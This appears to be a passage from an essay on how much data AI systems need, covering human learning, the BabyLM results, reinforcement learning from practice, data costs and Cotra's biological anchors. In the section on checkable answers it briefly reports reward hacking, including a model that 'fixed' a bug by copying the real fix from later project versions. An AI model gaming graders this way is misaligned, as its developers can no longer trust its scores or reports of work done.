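Perhaps evolution has already done most of the training, and a newborn starts with the results. The usual objection is that the genome is too small to hold them. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so at 2 bits per letter it holds roughly 750 megabytes. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives about 700 megabytes. Patel gives 3 gigabytes, apparently by counting a byte for each letter, and adds that only 1% to 2% of the genome codes for proteins.

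Even the small version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, needs about 12 gigabytes of memory, and the largest models take up terabytes. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body, and it can't contain English or Japanese, since children learn whichever language the people around them speak.

This rules out inherited knowledge on the scale of a trained model, but not an inherited way of learning. The instructions for training a neural network are short, while the resulting parameters take up a lot of space. Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings for learning and good loss functions, meaning the goals a brain adjusts itself to achieve. Each person's brain would still do the equivalent of training the parameters within their lifetime. If so, evolution's contribution was enormous, but a developer who discovered the same compact rules could use them without repeating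 evolution's search.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children are born with constraints on what a grammar can be, since they reliably settle on the right grammar even though the sentences they hear are consistent with infinitely many. Such constraints could easily fit in the genome.

Branwen doubts that the brain has a greatly superior design. Human brains look like scaled-up primate brains, and searches for the major mutations that made humans special have failed. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that real neurons could follow, but none has outperformed backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust each parameter in a network. Their failure is reasonable evidence that the neuroscience literature contains no easy improvement, but weaker evidence that the brain lacks a better rule, because researchers may not have found the one it uses.

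Patel's second reply doesn't depend on the genome. If pretraining only makes up for evolution, a pretrained model should learn new skills about as quickly as an educated person does. Instead, developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill, while a programmer can pick up another programming language without 100 professors.

### Sight, hearing and touch

People also learn from their senses, which a count of words leaves out. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, counting everything they see and hear. That narrows the gap a great deal, but if the total is 100 billion, DeepSeek's model still had 330 times as much data as a person.

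Counting the raw signal from the eyes, ears and skin gives much higher totals, which can rival the largest training sets. Branwen objects that nearly all of this signal is predictable, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. Models can represent an image in a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. At 500 tokens per waking second, vision would come to about 165 billion tokens by age 18, which is within Patel's range.

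Blind and deaf people miss a large part of this sensory input, yet their general intelligence is typically normal. This is the best evidence that the senses don't explain why people need far less text than language models. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. That depends on how much signing they see, though, and fluent signers may get about as much language as anyone else.

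The argument shows that no single sense is essential, but not that people could do without sensory experience altogether. Someone born blind still handles objects, moves around and hears other people. A language model has none of these experiences, and no human case is closely comparable.

Experiments with machines have so far given little support to the idea that people need less text because they also learn through their senses. According to Branwen, in an account last revised in May 2025, adding images and other media to training has not much changed how quickly models improve with data. Training on robot data had not helped with other tasks, while language models had helped robots considerably.

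### Choosing what to learn

A child can ask questions and try things out, while a model in pretraining has to learn from the text it is given. In principle, choosing what to test can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose a learner wants to find the temperature at which a material melts, to within one part in a thousand of the possible range. It needs about 10 tests if it always tests the middle of the remaining range, but on the order of 1,000 if it picks temperatures at random. Branwen accepts that an advantage like this could account for the entire gap between people and models.

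But children don't seem to select anything close to the best possible data. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game more or less at random. Branwen recalls spending weeks as a child making Mario jump into the first pit of a video game because his death sounded funny. Children could still get a smaller benefit from asking what a word means when they need to know it, but few experiments with language models have tried to reproduce this.

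### How much a larger brain could explain

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any current model. Patel compares the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, with the about 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. If a synapse is worth about one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger.

The scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, E + A/N^α + B/D^β for N parameters and D tokens, puts a limit on what size can do. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so 1% more parameters costs the same as 1% more tokens. A developer has found the best split when both would lower the loss by the same amount, which happens when

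αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The size penalty is then β/α times the data penalty, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. A model with unlimited parameters has no size penalty. It can therefore train on fewer tokens, D′, until its data penalty alone has grown to the same total:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Solving for the saving gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published exponents (α = 0.34, β = 0.28), unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. With the corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues (α = 0.348, β = 0.366), the factor is 7.1 for unlimited parameters and 4.1 for 20 times the parameters, which would match the brain's size.

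The result assumes that the original model is compute-optimal. Overtrained models were trained on more text than is compute-optimal for their size, so replacing one with a larger model could save more text. The table applies the corrected law to three real models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens needed with unlimited parameters | Saving | Remaining gap to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
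| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 190 billion | 7 times | 940 times |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 460 billion | 33 times | 2,300 times |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 90 billion | 166 times | 450 times |

In every case, the unlimited model would still need hundreds or thousands of times more language than a person hears and reads. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

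The derivation also relies on the law in a region where it may not hold. A model with unlimited parameters has almost no tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the law fitted badly when that ratio was very low. The five runs with the lowest ratios, all below 0.4, had unusually high losses and were left out of the main fit. Xu, Wu and colleagues later found that a shortage of text does more harm to larger models. Both findings suggest that ordinary training would save even less than the formula implies.

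Better training could save more data, since the law describes one particular method. Kim and colleagues estimate a 5.2-fold saving. Multiplying that by the 7.1 above would count the benefit of model size twice, and would still give only a 37-fold saving.

### Very large models on very little text

Branwen suggests that brains learn efficiently because they are so large relative to their data. A person has about 500,000 synapses for every token heard or read by adulthood, while a compute-optimal model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens. Branwen also suggests that developers have never trained models in the way needed to benefit from being so large relative to their data.

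The proposal builds on grokking, an effect researchers first saw in small networks trained on arithmetic. Such a network soon memorizes the training problems but fails on new ones. If training continues long after that, the network sometimes begins to solve new problems too, because it has replaced its memorized answers with a general procedure. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, makes this more likely because memorizing many separate answers takes larger parameters than following one rule.

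To get the same change in a language model, Branwen would use perhaps 100 trillion parameters and only about 100 million words of carefully filtered, highly varied text. The learning rate would rise and fall in cycles. A high rate would "catapult" the model out of solutions based on memorization, and as the rate fell, the model could settle into a more general solution. Much like a child, the model would perform badly for much of its training and remember little of what it read.

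Branwen rates the idea "unlikely". A first test that needs little compute would be to train small models on arithmetic, some in the ordinary way and some in the proposed way, and compare them on the hardest 0.1% of problems. The new method would pass if its errors on those problems fell faster as training grew, even if it did worse on average.

Kim and colleagues successfully trained larger models with strong weight decay, which supports part of this proposal, but the estimated gain from unlimited model size was equivalent to only 2.3 times as much text. They weren't trying to trigger grokking, so their result doesn't refute the proposal, but it shows no sign of the thousandfold improvement that would be needed.

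### Comparisons on equal terms

The puzzle is deeper because neural networks often learn about as efficiently as people or animals when both face the same narrow task. Branwen collects several examples:

- Models can begin to translate a language they have never encountered after receiving a single grammar book in their context.
- In video games altered so that people can't rely on what they already know about ladders, keys and enemies, people lose much of their advantage in learning speed.
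- Researchers have raised chicks in controlled virtual surroundings and found that a vision model trained on comparable input learns to see about as well.
- AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, looks much less wasteful next to all the games that professionals have played throughout history than next to one player's career.

A human grandmaster plays far fewer games than AlphaZero did, but learns from books and teachers that pass on the experience of thousands of earlier players. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether those players' games are counted too. A language model also learns from the recorded experience of earlier people, so culture can't explain why it needs so much more text than a person does.

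The game experiment is more informative. It suggests that adults learn new things quickly largely because they already know so much, and a pretrained model is in a similar position when it learns from its context. On this view, acquiring the first broad base of knowledge takes the most data. Patel's complaint that each new skill requires so many experts is about changing a model's parameters, but models may well learn much faster from examples in their context.

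### What models learn from 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests what current methods can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller track. The organizers supply a mixture of conversations with children, film subtitles, children's stories and simplified Wikipedia articles.

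*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models. Some did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. They fell short of people on a set of language-understanding tasks and did little better than guessing on basic world knowledge. In the main track, the best new entry scored 58.4 on language tasks, while the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, scored up to 63.0 when the organizers retrained it as a baseline.

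Bazin and colleagues compared the best models from several years of this research. The highest BLiMP scores were 81% with 10 million words of training text and 86% with 100 million, while an individual person scores roughly 90%. Ten times the text added only five points, and models trained on 100 million words seldom mastered what those trained on 10 million had failed to learn.

Rarer constructions were much harder for the models. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner that moved the first "is" would get "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children seldom hear sentences that show which rule is right. Models trained on up to 50 million words did hardly better than chance on questions like this, whatever the kind of text.

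Some researchers have argued that language models refute Chomsky by learning grammar without inborn constraints. Bazin and colleagues reply that models have done this only with far more text than a person encounters. They also say that the models' failures with less text don't prove Chomsky right, since a different learner without such constraints might succeed.

The kind of text doesn't seem to explain the difference either. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as those trained on Wikipedia. Learning by interaction hasn't helped much so far. In 2025, the winning entry in a new interaction track wrote endings to stories and learned from a larger model's scores for coherence, readability and creativity. Models in the ordinary text track generally did better.

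*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026 covering English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that by early May, the track's best scores on tests like BLiMP were 80.75% in English, 81.70% in Dutch and 78.60% in Chinese. It also describes a French model that scored 85.97% on a French test. The tests differ between languages, but models evidently learn a good deal of grammar from this much text in each of them.

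The challenge also complicates Branwen's point about learning from context. The organizers had hoped to test models by giving them examples in a prompt, but models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn that way. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the mechanism needed for this appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Present models therefore need at least 12 times the language a person takes in by age 18 before they can learn quickly from examples. That is still less than a six-thousandth of DeepSeek's training set, so this ability doesn't explain why developers use trillions of tokens.

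### Models trained on one child's recordings

Some researchers train models only on what particular children saw and heard. Feng and colleagues used transcripts from BabyView, a collection of videos from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months. The transcripts for the largest English-speaking family contained 725,000 tokens, and those for all 20 families contained 2.8 million. On a grammar test where guessing gives 50%, a GPT-2 model scored 58% after training on the largest family's transcripts and 67% after training on all 20 families' transcripts. Its score on world knowledge stayed at 50%.

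These scores are weak evidence of what a model would learn from a whole childhood. At Patel's 2,000 words an hour, 725,000 tokens is about three weeks of a child's waking life, and the recordings from all 20 families amount to about three months.

In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained 144 models on samples of 100,000 words, each from one of 16 children's homes, and tested them on new recordings from every home. All the models were better at predicting speech from their own child's home. But about 95% of that advantage came from words missing from the training sample, which made up only 6% of the test, so the models benefited mostly from familiar vocabulary. A simple program that counts sequences of up to five words reproduced much of the pattern between homes, with a correlation of 0.91. Mixing several children's speech improved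 prediction for the whole group but had no clear effect on grammar.

With so little data, a neural network may be learning little more than word frequencies and common phrases. Video gives a model something else to connect the words to. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 221 hours of recordings from one child, about 2% of the child's waking time between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They tested whether a model could match a word such as "ball" to the right one of four pictures. An earlier method was right 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so even this small part of a child's experience is enough to start learning what words mean.

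However, that method went through the shuffled recordings 400 times, while a child lives through events once and in order. When Jiang and colleagues gave the same method a single pass in the original order, its score fell to 28%. Their own method, which divides the recordings into events and keeps returning to stored examples from earlier events, reached 43%.

Researchers disagree about how closely such repetition resembles human memory. The BabyLM organizers originally allowed unlimited passes over the text, reasoning that people can return to their memories, but later set a limit of ten. Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has justified treating a memory like a second reading. Jiang and colleagues' model also depended on remembering a great deal. Its best score was 45% when it could store up to 60% of the video, but 38% when it could store 12%.

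## Data from practice rather than from existing text

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to get training data from a model's own attempts at tasks. Successful attempts become new data, so the supply depends on tasks, ways to check the results and computing power rather than on how much people have written.

### How attempts become training data

For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use the tasks for this kind of reinforcement learning. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, usually a program or another model, that scores the result. The model works in an environment, meaning the software and files it can act on. In one of their examples, the environment is a copy of a software project with a bug in it, the instruction is to fix the bug, and the grader runs the project's tests.

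Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at the fix and 4 of them pass. A common method called GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.0625, so each successful attempt gets +0.9375 and each failed one gets −0.0625. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts slightly less probable. Next time, perhaps 8 of 64 attempts will pass. Patel describes this in *The data black hole at the center of AI* as a kind of synthetic data generation, in which a developer uses a lot of compute to find the good data.

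If all 64 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if they all pass. *F-GRPO* (2026) writes μ for the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − μ)^N

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 64 attempts | At least one success in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
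| 1 in 10 | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 0.006% | 0.1% |

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. Such filtering can remove most of a collection. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, started with 10,000 tasks and kept about 2,000 after removing those that were too easy, too hard or possibly faulty.

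### Why practice needs a head start

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested four training methods on a task that a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every time. The model had to find the path to a given point on a map with ten branches, each ten points long. It still never succeeded after training with any of the four methods, although three of them were meant to help when successes are rare.

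Adding an equal number of easier maps, with five branches of five points, solved the problem. A model trained only on these easier maps got about 65% of the harder ones right. But maps with just two branches didn't help, because the model learned to try two branches and then stop.

A model can therefore work up from easier tasks to harder ones, provided it can already solve some of the easier ones. For language tasks, that initial ability comes from text. A model choosing at random from 50,257 tokens would produce a particular 20-token answer about once in 10^94 attempts. Pretraining raises the chance enough for practice to improve it further. Patel argues that developers need human demonstrations for the same reason. If the model can practice, text only has to teach a skill well enough for the model to succeed occasionally. Nobody seems to have measured how little text that would take across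 the skills AGI needs.

A weak starting model may also learn the wrong thing. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training can settle on a faulty procedure that sometimes gives correct answers. Similarly, a pupil can correctly reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, though this method fails for most fractions.

### Why checkable answers matter

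A program that checks answers always gives the same answer the same score, and it costs almost nothing to run. The alternative is a reward model, which learns from human judgments to predict how good an answer is. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends programs where possible, because a model in training can find answers that a reward model overrates. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task.

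Programs can have gaps too. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that "fixed" a bug by finding the real fix in later versions of the project. Even widely used tests can be poor. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (硅星人, 2026), an article on Chinese data companies, reports that OpenAI has stopped using the coding test SWE-bench Verified, and that an audit of 138 of the test's tasks found substantial problems in 59.4%. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) adds that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

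A checker doesn't have to be perfect, though. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) subtracts the share of wrong answers a checker accepts from the share of right answers it accepts. The checker's mistakes mostly just slow learning if the difference is positive, but wrong answers take over if it is negative. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would have a difference of 60 percentage points, well above zero. Experiments with a small programming model matched the prediction, but they used artificial errors. Reward hacking is harder to deal with, because training steers the model toward whichever wrong answers the checker accepts.

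Practice can also help where no program can check the answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on open-ended conversation with a reward model also brought large gains in reasoning and coding. Training on checkable answers improved reasoning but helped conversation far less than training with the reward model did. The reward model still depends on human judgments, so this approach needs new data from people.

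Long tasks are also difficult because the chance of failure compounds with each step. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) give the example of a six-step purchase in which each step succeeds 90% of the time, so the whole purchase succeeds only 53% of the time. At the same rate, a 100-step task would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, which is too rare for practice to get started. They argue that the scarce resource is outside confirmation, such as a cleared payment or an arrived shipment, rather than text. Both work for Alibaba, which runs the kind of marketplace they recommend as a source of such data, but this does not affect the arithmetic.

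### AlphaZero and the advantages of games

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without human examples. It started with only the rules of each game and improved by playing against itself.

At each turn, AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search program looks ahead through hundreds of continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. After the game, training adjusts the network to suggest the moves the search selected and to predict the actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. In the version Silver, Hubert and colleagues described in 2018, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 and losing 6.

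Games avoid the two difficulties described above. The rules determine who won, so the check is perfect. Because AlphaZero plays against itself, one side wins every game that isn't a draw, even when both play at random. The opponent also improves at the same rate, so the games never become too easy or too hard. The rules completely describe the game, so millions of simulated games are as good as real ones.

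Mathematics and programming have reliable checks, but random attempts at them almost never succeed, so a model must first learn from text. Business negotiation lacks even a reliable check. A model can play both buyer and seller, but it learns only how its own imitation of a buyer behaves. Reed argues that some of the necessary information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until real people make choices.

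### Mathematics beyond the training text

The mathematics results of late 2026 are strong evidence that models can go beyond what people have written. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, OpenAI posted the manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, on October 6, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9%.

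Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* describes the machine-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of another refutation ten days earlier with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

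None of these proofs can have been in the training text, because nobody had found them. Many published results even assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. A model trained on human writing can therefore do more than repeat or average what people already know, at least in mathematics.

This doesn't show that the models could have succeeded with less text. In October, OpenAI also released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a committee that included Douglas and Gross accepted the proof but said it rested on earlier human work that OpenAI had not properly credited. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* reports that AI-assisted searches broke records for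 elliptic curves with a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Earlier work like this appears in a few specialized papers, the kind of rare text that a careless filter would remove.

The results don't show that models need all the world's text either. A training set with every mathematics paper and hardly any celebrity news might have worked just as well. To find out, a developer would have to train one model on most available text and another on a small selection, give both the same practice, and compare them on open problems. No laboratory has reported doing this.

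### Is better data behind most recent progress?

Patel thinks AI has improved mainly through more and better data, including data from reinforcement learning, and doubts that models learn much more efficiently than before. He points to how specific the purchased data is. Companies such as Mercor and Surge advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, for lawyers to write realistic merger reviews, and for consultants to write market research. Hundreds of experts work on each skill, and they also write scoring criteria and explain their reasoning. Forethought mentions an OpenAI project that reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

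Patel's other evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI. Rivals can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but they can't copy its architecture or training tricks that way. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if those tricks were responsible for most progress.

The short lag is weak evidence for this. A model's answers reflect everything that made it good, including its architecture, so a rival who trains on them can benefit from a better algorithm without knowing what it is. Training methods also spread because DeepSeek publishes much of what it does and researchers change employers, and two laboratories can discover the same improvement independently. The lag may also look shorter than it is if developers of open models train heavily for popular benchmarks.

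Rivals can also buy the data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and is seeking more Chinese developers as clients. These purchases fit Patel's view that data matters a great deal, but they also mean that we can't use the lag to measure how much rivals gain from copying answers.

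Better support comes from studies of how much performance developers get from a given amount of compute. Reed cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute much of the improvement to better data, and Forethought finds this quite plausible. These studies can understate the contribution of improvements in model design that make very large training runs possible.

In reinforcement learning, it is also hard to say what counts as data. A developer spends compute to produce successful attempts and then trains on them, so one could credit the result to either the compute or the data. Patel's claim includes the compute used to produce data, which makes it easier to accept but harder to test against the alternative that compute is what matters.

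### What laboratories spend on practice

The largest purchases of expert data are still small compared with spending on computing. The table combines Barber and Denain's figures with several more recent ones. The Mercor figure comes from a financial document that The Information obtained, as relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The Anthropic figure comes from Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

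| Item | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One training task | Usually $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Compute for training on one task | About $2,400 | Barber and Denain |
| Working copy of a website | About $20,000, or $300,000 for a product like Slack | Barber and Denain |
| Record of one person's actions in an app, in China | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) | 硅星人 |
| Record of a complete piece of work, in China | About 10,000 yuan ($1,500) | 硅星人 |
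| Mercor's revenue, first half of 2026 | $614 million | 茄子 |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Josh You |

Mercor gets about 91% of its revenue from AI developers. It pays about two thirds of its total revenue to its contractors, which came to roughly $410 million in six months. In 2025, Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments the following year. Its compute now costs about $40 billion a year.

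Even if every occupation needs its own tasks, the cost might be manageable. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations and each needs 5,000 tasks at $1,000 apiece. The tasks would cost $5 billion, and the compute to train on them another $12 billion. The $17 billion total is about five months of Anthropic's current spending on compute. The numbers of occupations and tasks are invented, but cost alone would rule out making tasks for every occupation only if those numbers were far too low.

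Good data is hard to buy. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them, checking their work and making sure they didn't use language models to do it. According to 硅星人, Chinese laboratories have begun to test whether purchased data improves their models, and have blacklisted some suppliers.

### Work that leaves no written record

If nobody recorded a piece of work, there is no record of it to buy. Reed points out that most text about work describes it or gives advice, without recording the steps. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself, and programmers have published an enormous amount of it. There is no comparable collection for raising money from investors. Reed compares training on text for most jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

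Reed probably overstates how scarce this data is. Court transcripts record real arguments, and published emails record real negotiations, though these are a small and unusual sample. People also start most jobs without a record of how someone else did them, and learn from a little instruction and their own mistakes. A system that could learn as well as people do in this way would need the chance to do the job more than it would need records of others doing it.

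Until then, developers could record people at work. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. Skills specific to one position would take longer to capture because only one person does that job.

Companies may refuse to let AI developers collect this data. Their data often protects them from competitors, and employees may not want to train their replacements. Forethought expects many firms to agree if the resulting system works only for them. That would protect the firm, but developers would have to collect similar data again at the next one.

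### Does practice on one task help with another?

The more a skill transfers, the fewer jobs developers need to cover separately. Reed thinks each ability mostly needs its own practice, and cites Mechanize, an environment builder that describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to correct a single weakness.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with two small models and five environments, including online shopping, household chores and a crafting game. They trained each model in one environment and tested it in all five.

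| Model | Average gain in the training environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 50.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 7 billion parameters | 41.5 points | 3.4 points |

Training in one environment sometimes lowered scores in another. The larger model's shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after it practiced in BabyAI, a simple grid world. Transfer within an environment was much better. Practice on easy shopping tasks raised the same model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on a mixture of environments gave more consistent results than training on one.

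Other studies trained models on many environments and found more transfer. Training on Rufus-Air's roughly 2,000 tasks, drawn from a collection of 1,000 artificial environments, raised scores on two outside tests of tool use by 7.8 and 9.8 points. After practicing on computer-generated problems, the model in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) earned 3.4 times as much as before in a simulated shop, and its travel-planning score rose from 0.70 to 0.79. These tasks all involve using software and planning, so they are more alike than accounting and nursing are.

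Studies disagree about which kinds of reasoning practice transfer to other fields. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), practice in mathematics helped in every other field tested, but practice in other fields did little for mathematics or made it worse. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that mathematics improved with practice in any of four fields, while logic and puzzles each improved mainly with practice in the same field. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought mathematics tasks transferred relatively poorly. The models and tests differed, so there is probably no simple rule about which subjects transfer.

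The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) suggests that practice transfers well in mathematics, code and science because pretraining text covers them thoroughly. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly brings out and refines what a model already learned from text. If that is right, practice can't easily replace text about a field, and cutting that text might also make practice less effective.

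The best argument for general skill is about learning methods rather than trained models. Forethought notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method works for both. The transformer, the network design behind language models, also began with text and now works for images, sound and robot control. A method that learned new jobs quickly would still need some experience of each one, but it could make separate collections of expert data unnecessary, even if today's trained models transfer poorly.

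For present methods, the evidence favors a position between the two views. Jobs share many skills, such as reading documents, using spreadsheets and checking results, and practice in varied environments seems to improve these. Models still need separate data to learn the details of each job. The studies above mostly used small models, so they may underestimate transfer in the largest ones.

### Video and robots

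Video is plentiful and could cover physical work that people seldom describe in writing. At 500 tokens per second and 2,000 working hours a year, Forethought's 300 years of experience would come to about 1.1 trillion tokens for a single occupation, or a thirtieth of DeepSeek V4-Pro's training set. Most of those tokens would be highly predictable, though.

Recordings of physical work also leave out information that a model needs. A video of a mechanic tightening a bolt doesn't show how hard the mechanic pulled or what the resistance felt like. To learn from it, a model has to work out the missing actions or combine the video with data from a robot. A screen recording of computer work can include every click and keystroke, so a model can learn which action the person took.

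Robot data has been disappointing so far. Patel notes that a person can learn within hours to operate a robot arm remotely, so the machines can do much more than AI can make them do. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but robots still can't do complex, open-ended work. Branwen reported that robot data had not helped with other tasks either.

Practice is slow in the physical world. A model can attempt 64 coding tasks at once, but 64 attempts at a five-minute repair take one robot over five hours, not counting the time to put everything back. Simulations are much faster, but a robot that practices in one may fail when it meets something the simulation left out, such as a rusty bolt. A system trained without any robot data could still meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which leaves out physical abilities, but it could not replace a mechanic.

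## Forecasts that calculate how much data AGI needs

Two forecasts calculate how much training a very capable AI system would need, then estimate when a developer could afford it. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) starts from the human brain, while Barnett and Besiroglu start from the scaling law for text. Both forecast transformative AI rather than AGI, and both treat computation as the scarce input. Their assumptions about data still strongly affect the predicted date, because processing each extra data point takes computation.

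### The biological anchors formula

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Four of her six estimates use this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much as a person takes in during one second. For a reader, that is three or four words. Cotra's central estimate is 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain.
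- P is the number of parameters. Her central estimate is about 3 × 10^14, which she got from F and the usual ratio of computation to parameters in neural networks.
- K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs. In a worked example, Cotra sets K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, so a model twice as large needs 1.74 times as many data points.
- H is the effective horizon length, measured in subjective seconds per data point. It is how much experience the model must process, on average, to tell whether a small change made it better or worse.

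A model that predicts text gets feedback on every token, so its horizon is about one token. Someone learning to run a company may wait months to find out whether a decision was good.

The worked example concerns a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Cotra assumes 3 billion parameters, which calls for about 65 billion data points. Each data point is an hour of play, or 3,600 seconds, and each second takes 10^11 FLOP. The total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. (The printed calculation has 10^11 in place of the number of parameters, but the result matches 3 billion.)

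The formula gives sensible amounts of data for language models. It calls for 0.8 trillion data points for a model the size of Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

### The six anchors and their results

Cotra calls her estimates anchors because each one ties the computation needed to something in biology. The weights in the table are the probabilities she gave the anchors, as Epoch AI summarized them in 2022.

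| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation up to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^27 to 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Formula, with H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | Formula, with one parameter per byte of the genome and H from 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Formula, with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
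| Long horizon | Formula, with H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low.

The lifetime anchor starts with a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, which comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because existing models needed far more data than a person gets. She then reduced the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already have afforded, since nobody had built transformative AI with them. This raised the median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

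For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10^16 seconds of evolution by 10^25 FLOP per second. Most of that computation happens in creatures about as simple as nematode worms, because there are so many of them.

### Why the three horizons differ so much

The short, medium and long horizon anchors use the same F, P, K and α. They therefore describe the same model and the same number of data points, and differ only in how much experience goes into each data point.

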